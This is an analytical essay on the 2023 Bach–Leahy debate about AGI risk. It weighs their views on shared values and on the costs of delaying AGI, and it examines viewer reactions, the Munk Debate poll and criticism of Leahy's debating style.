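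Trazzi asked Bach whether he would accept $10 to let someone kill his dog if every memory of the dog were then erased from him and his family. Bach said no and didn't explain. It isn't obvious how the longest game rules the trade out, since nobody in the family would miss the dog. He could have said that an agent who sells its dependants for $10 makes a bad partner, or that the dog's life matters to the dog. But he answered before giving any theory, much as Leahy does about his mother.

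The case gives some support to Leahy's claim that people share enough values to guide an AI, though Trazzi chose an easy case. People soon disagree about harder ones. Bach has been a vegetarian since he was 14, but he told Trazzi that he had no rational argument for putting animals' suffering above one's own nutrition, and that his children could choose differently. When Trazzi asked how he plays the longest game from day to day, Bach said he mostly tries to survive until his kids have left home and to be good to his friends and family. Trazzi pointed out that this is quite close to what Leahy cares about.

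### Dying anyway, and what a delay costs

When Trazzi read "you die, Joscha, you die" back to him, Bach partly agreed. He said good AGI won't happen by magic and somebody has to build it, though it needn't be Trazzi. Later, Trazzi asked whether AI that makes the right decisions would come by default, and Bach said no. He compared current AI to golems, the clay figures of Jewish legend that follow whatever script someone puts under their tongue. If the script is wrong, he said, they might be hard to stop.

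Bach also answered that he expected to die within the next thirty years or so anyway. He said Trazzi was certain to die too, while AGI might or might not kill him. Part of his reasoning is that personal identity is a fiction, a story the brain tells about a person who continues from one day to the next. He says people who give up this story lose their fear of death.

Even if Bach is right about identity, this is mostly a reply to the fear of one's own death. When one person dies, other people carry on, and Bach finds this consoling. He told Trazzi that becoming a parent had made him see his life as part of a family line, and that his own parents don't want to live forever. Extinction would end that line and cut short the game he wants people to prolong, so by his own standard it is far worse than everyone now alive dying of old age.

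Economists can also treat the two dangers separately. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) combines individual mortality and extinction risk in a single model and starts from the familiar idea that people who might die have a reason to give less weight to the future. Bach's reply has some force here. If AGI could stop people from dying, an 80-year-old has a reason to want it soon, while a 20-year-old can wait. Trazzi made much the same point.

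A rough calculation, which neither Bach nor Leahy made, illustrates the trade-off in delaying AGI. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, or 60 million out of 8 billion. If AGI would end all of these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly, and only people now alive count, then a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average, so the delay would save lives overall if it cut the risk by more than about that much.

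The threshold is lower if AGI is very dangerous, because many of the people who die during the delay would have died in the extinction anyway. If *q* is the risk of extinction from going ahead now, the expected share of people who survive is 1 − *q*. If everyone waits a year and the risk falls by *d*, that share becomes 0.9925 × (1 − *q* + *d*). Waiting is better when *d* is greater than about 0.0076 × (1 − *q*).

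| Risk of extinction if AGI arrives now | Reduction that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.68 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.38 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.08 percentage points |

The last row uses Trazzi's odds for the bacterium. At those odds, even a tiny improvement in safety is worth a year. Trazzi added that Bach had his own reasons to want better odds, since going too fast could destroy the strange and interesting futures Bach hopes for. Bach replied that he himself wasn't important and that preventing AGI would lock in a worse world. Trazzi said he didn't want to lock anything in.

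The assumptions matter a lot. If one also counts 100 billion possible future people and assumes that a year's delay doesn't reduce their number, the first threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.06 percentage points. But people now alive are getting older, so each further year of delay leads to more deaths than the last. A pause can also be dangerous in itself. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a laboratory that stops making its AI more capable still faces a hazard from the AI it already has. If that hazard were 0.1 percentage points a year, a delay would have to cut the later risk by about 0.85 points to be worthwhile in the low-risk case.

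In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out much fuller versions of this sum. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and concludes that people now alive should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. Although higher risk makes waiting more attractive in the table, the best timing depends on how fast the risk is falling. If a year of safety research cuts the risk from 55% to 50%, it is worth waiting, but if the next year would only cut it to 49.9%, the sum favours going ahead despite a 50% chance of killing everyone.

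Many people would take that as a reason to reject the assumptions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he says a final judgment would have to include other important factors. Those people also tend to care about their children and about the world continuing after them, which is left out if only their own lives are counted. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 when he wrote that, and he feared that AI would kill him before he reached 65.

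Mortality gives people a reason not to wait forever, but it supports hurrying only if waiting does little for safety. Bach believes that delay rarely improves anything, but Leahy doesn't. Bach didn't seem to be in a hurry himself, though. When Trazzi asked him about modifying and uploading his mind, Bach said he would like to, but not prematurely and not necessarily before he died.

### Bach's view in 2026

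Bach gave a more recent account of values to the podcaster Jim Rutt, in *EP 334 Worldviews*. The conversation was friendly and wasn't about AI risk; Rutt is chairman emeritus of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, which Bach founded. Bach still thought that meaning comes from "God" in his sense, the best agent that people can create together, but he built up to this idea from families. He said that a family is an agent of its own, and that its members can ask what it needs from them as well as what they want from it. He said the same of villages, companies and countries, and added that when two groups meet, each can ask the other to justify its purposes.

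Leahy also starts with his family, but he cares about the particular people in it, whereas Bach sees a family as something its members serve. This difference would matter for an AGI trying to please both men, because what is good for a group isn't always good for everyone in it.

Bach has perhaps moved a little closer to Leahy on another point. In 2023, he explained agency to Trazzi using the neuroscientist Karl Friston's idea that agents minimise free energy, which roughly means reducing the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. He later told Rutt that this isn't the best description of what people do, and that getting a cup of coffee or finding a life partner might matter more to him. He was describing how people behave, not how they should, but the remark sounds a bit like Leahy's impatience with thermodynamics.

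Rutt asked whether all this had a fundamental basis in moral value or was just pragmatic. Bach said that higher purposes have to show up in everyday life. He is wary of politicians who can't maintain a good relationship with their children, and he said that what counts in the end is whether someone harms or helps others. That is a reasonable way to judge politicians, because they have records and voters can remove them. It helps much less in deciding whether to switch on an AGI, because people would see what it did only after switching it on.

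## How viewers and commentators judged the exchange

Few people seem to have written about the debate at any length. The website 3 Quarks Daily, which collects links to essays and videos, linked to it on 22 June 2023, but the link doesn't show what the site's editors thought of it. Searches of Reddit, X and LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, found almost no discussion, though they may have missed some. Scarfe doesn't seem to have said later who he thought did better. The remaining evidence is a handful of viewers' comments, the programme's own summary and Trazzi's follow-up interview.

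### What viewers wrote

A copy of Machine Learning Street Talk's video page preserves about a dozen of its 21 comments, including the list of quotations. Most of the others are positive. One viewer agreed and disagreed with each man at different points and liked both their styles. Another thought they were a perfect combination. A third said that parts of the exchange were a debate but that the two seemed to agree on quite a lot, and someone else wanted the programme to call these events discussions. One enthusiastic viewer took two hours to get through the first 15 minutes.

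The sharper comments are about the speakers' manner. One viewer admired Bach for speaking with empathy and respect, and added that people stop listening when a speaker shows neither. Another found Leahy annoying and standoffish. The viewer complained that he brushed subjects aside and assumed he knew where the conversation would go, when he should have used the debate to explain his views in detail.

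That complaint has some merit. Leahy said he didn't care about thermodynamic processes, and Bach's whole account of life starts from them. But someone who expects AI to kill his family may reasonably want to postpone a long discussion of entropy. Bach also cut short the subject of free will. He said they couldn't do it justice and only briefly defined it as an agent's representation of making a decision for the first time under uncertainty.

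Two viewers responded to specific ideas of Bach's. One liked his suggestion that companies and institutions are more than arbitrary inventions, that they work somewhat like living organisms, and that AI is a natural and perhaps inevitable product of them. The other asked why Bach assumed, about 43 minutes in, that our reality is an attractor, a state that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points. As far as this viewer could see, quantum mechanics makes all possible worlds equally possible.

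That was a good question, and it matters for the argument about steering. If history has an attractor, a small push changes little because events drift back to their earlier course. Leahy would then need a push big enough to send them somewhere else. No reply from Bach appears under the comment.

None of these viewers reported changing their mind. They are also an unusual sample, since they chose to watch a technical programme and write about it, and some were already fans. Their comments are fairly good evidence that Leahy's manner put off at least one person who wanted to hear his argument, but they can't show how most viewers reacted or which speaker was right.

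### The programme's summary

Machine Learning Street Talk ended its summary of the debate by saying that both men "expressed optimism about the possibility of building beneficial AGI" and agreed that a lot of uncertainty remained. Leahy's closing remarks partly support this reading. He said the outcomes Bach liked were "outcomes I like too", but added, "This is not the default trajectory".

"Optimism" here can mean thinking that a good outcome is possible or thinking that it is likely. Leahy thought only that it was possible, which many people who are terrified of AI would also say. Bach thought it was likely.

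The claim about uncertainty has a similar problem. Earlier in the same summary, Bach is the one who is unsure how AI will progress and which scenarios are most likely. Leahy sounded much surer about what happens if nobody acts. He was unsure whether people would act, which is a different kind of uncertainty and a different reason to worry.

The programme also listed some things that could improve the odds: a shared purpose between people and AI, better coordination and control, and human values to guide progress. The first was Bach's idea and the other two were Leahy's, so listing them together makes the two men seem to agree more than they did. A few paragraphs earlier, the programme had reported Bach's objections to both of Leahy's ideas.

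These proposals can also conflict. Years spent trying to control AI worldwide are mostly wasted if Bach is right, and if Leahy is right, building the independent-minded AI that Bach wants before anyone knows how to make it safe could cause human extinction. Someone could still work on both, for instance by studying small systems while governments restrict large ones, but neither man's position necessarily leads to that approach.

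The summary also omits the heated parts of the debate, including the mention of Leahy's mother and his warning to Bach that "you die". It therefore gives readers little sense of why a viewer found Leahy annoying.

### Trazzi's verdict

Trazzi gave the fullest known response to the debate, but he wasn't a neutral judge. Leahy had already been a guest on his show, and Trazzi told Bach that he considered AI the main threat to humanity, ahead of problems such as climate change. On The Inside View, he told Bach, "I don't think you've really replied to Connor", then read Leahy's warning back to him, though he didn't declare a winner.

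Bach didn't dispute that, and he then answered the warning. The viewer's incomplete list of quotations from the debate contains no earlier reply, so Trazzi's complaint was probably fair, at least about that part of the debate.

Trazzi also defended Leahy against Bach's charge that he was only stating preferences. Trazzi understood Leahy to be arguing that people can discuss any moral theory they like but will still agree on some basic things, such as not enjoying pain. When Bach replied that some people do enjoy pain, Trazzi said that they enjoy it only in some contexts.

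Trazzi made the stronger argument in this exchange, because someone who seeks out pain can still object to a stranger inflicting it. But he may have been generous to Leahy, whose remark about his mother was much narrower than a claim about every moral theory.

After three hours, Trazzi said he hoped Bach had "said more things this time about AI risk", and asked him whether the discussion had changed his views. Bach didn't say it had. He advised frightened listeners to take a break and not to believe their thoughts too literally. He said nerdy people can reason themselves into a strange corner, and if their friends are the same, they may all feel doomed.

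This is kind advice to someone who can't sleep, but as a response to Leahy it explains why people might be afraid without showing that they are wrong. Bach's early remarks in the debate about groups and their incentives had done much the same. He was gentler than Leahy, but a worried listener could have found this dismissive too.

Trazzi had also collected questions on Twitter and Reddit, which give limited evidence of how the wider audience reacted. The most popular question was when Bach expected AGI and how he defined it. Another listener cited a remark from the debate, that European rules would ruin 80% of AI research, and asked whether Bach would support any regulation at all.

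### What a vote could have measured

The published descriptions of the debate don't mention a vote, so it is not known whether it changed viewers' opinions. The Munk Debate did poll its audience on the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. The post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* gives the first results, and a comment under it adds the final count.

| | Agreed | Disagreed |
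|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| First result after the debate | 61% | 39% |
| Final result | 64% | 36% |

The organiser's page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the motion. They won under the rules even though nearly two thirds of voters still disagreed with them.

Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they might change their minds. Announcing a news report on the result, Munk Debates (2023) wrote that only 3% had done so, but the poll measured only the net change. If the same 100 people voted both times, the final split of 64 to 36 could mean that just three people moved from yes to no. It could also mean that 36 moved from yes to no while all 33 who had started at no moved to yes, in which case 69 people changed their minds.

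Even the three points may mean little. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected votes by email, and the post's author didn't know how many people replied. Even with 500 respondents picked at random from a large audience, chance alone could easily have moved the result by about four points in either direction. The respondents also chose whether to reply, and people who answer an email about a debate may feel more strongly than those who don't.

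The author thought Bengio and Tegmark had much better arguments and was unpleasantly surprised that they seemed to have lost. He suspected that the debaters' manner was part of the reason. Mitchell had called Bengio and Tegmark's fears unscientific, and he speculated that this made LeCun look like a reasonable moderate, though he thought it hurt her own reputation. One reader disagreed and said she had come across as confident. Another thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and Tegmark had attacked straw men, but had still moved slightly towards Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had said nothing new to him.

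People who saw the same event disagreed about who had argued well, largely according to what they already believed. The comments on Bach and Leahy are probably biased in the same way, since a viewer who likes Bach's ideas will find it easier to like his tone.

Scarfe judged the Munk speakers by a stricter standard. In MLST's review of that event, he and Foster faulted even LeCun for making too general a case. They agreed strongly with Mitchell that people should judge the risk by evidence from existing AI. By that test, Scarfe might well have been unimpressed by both Leahy's warnings and Bach's hopes for conscious machines.

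A poll like the Munk Debate's would have suited Bach and Leahy's debate poorly. Bach thought AGI could destroy humanity, so he might have accepted the Munk motion, and a voter who sided with him could have voted either way. A better question would have been whether people can slow AI down, or whether they should try.

### The argument over Leahy's style

Leahy's manner came up again in 2024, after another debate on the same programme, MLST. His opponent, known online as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for faster technological progress. MLST billed the event as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, although one viewer of the Bach debate had asked for a "discussion". Leahy pressed Jezos on markets and the need for regulation, and Jezos warned against too much legislation and central control.

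Some of the criticism of Leahy came from LessWrong commenters who were themselves worried about AI. One feared that his combative public image would do more harm than good, and pointed out that other people in the field try to be friendly because it helps them get things done. Another complained that he gets opponents to state an ultimate goal and then pushes it to an absurd extreme.

They argued over an example from physics. Some physicists think the universe may be in a "false vacuum", a state that could collapse into a lower-energy one, releasing an enormous amount of energy and destroying everything. Jezos had spoken of maximising free energy, the energy available to do work, so Leahy asked whether Jezos's movement should want this collapse to happen.

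One commenter considered this plain bad faith. Another agreed that Leahy had debated very poorly but defended the question. Listeners normally assume that people would make sensible exceptions to their stated values, this commenter argued, but Jezos claimed that physics supported his, and the equations he relied on contain no such exceptions. He had to get any exceptions he wanted from somewhere else. That argument seems right, and it recalls Leahy's impatience with thermodynamics in the debate with Bach.

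One long review called the 2024 debate a good discussion and described Leahy's position as consistent and straightforward. The reviewer accepted that a few of Leahy's questions were close to traps but thought they had a clear purpose. He thought Leahy's remark about society relying on force to keep the peace was a tactical mistake because opponents could present it as a call for violence, though the reviewer was sure it was not one.

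Commenters on the Jezos debate were judging Leahy against a more provocative opponent, so their comments don't show how he did against Bach. The complaints are also nearly opposite. A viewer of the Bach debate thought Leahy wouldn't dig into his opponent's ideas, while a commenter on the Jezos debate thought he dug into them unfairly. Leahy may have overcorrected, or the two critics may have wanted different things from him.
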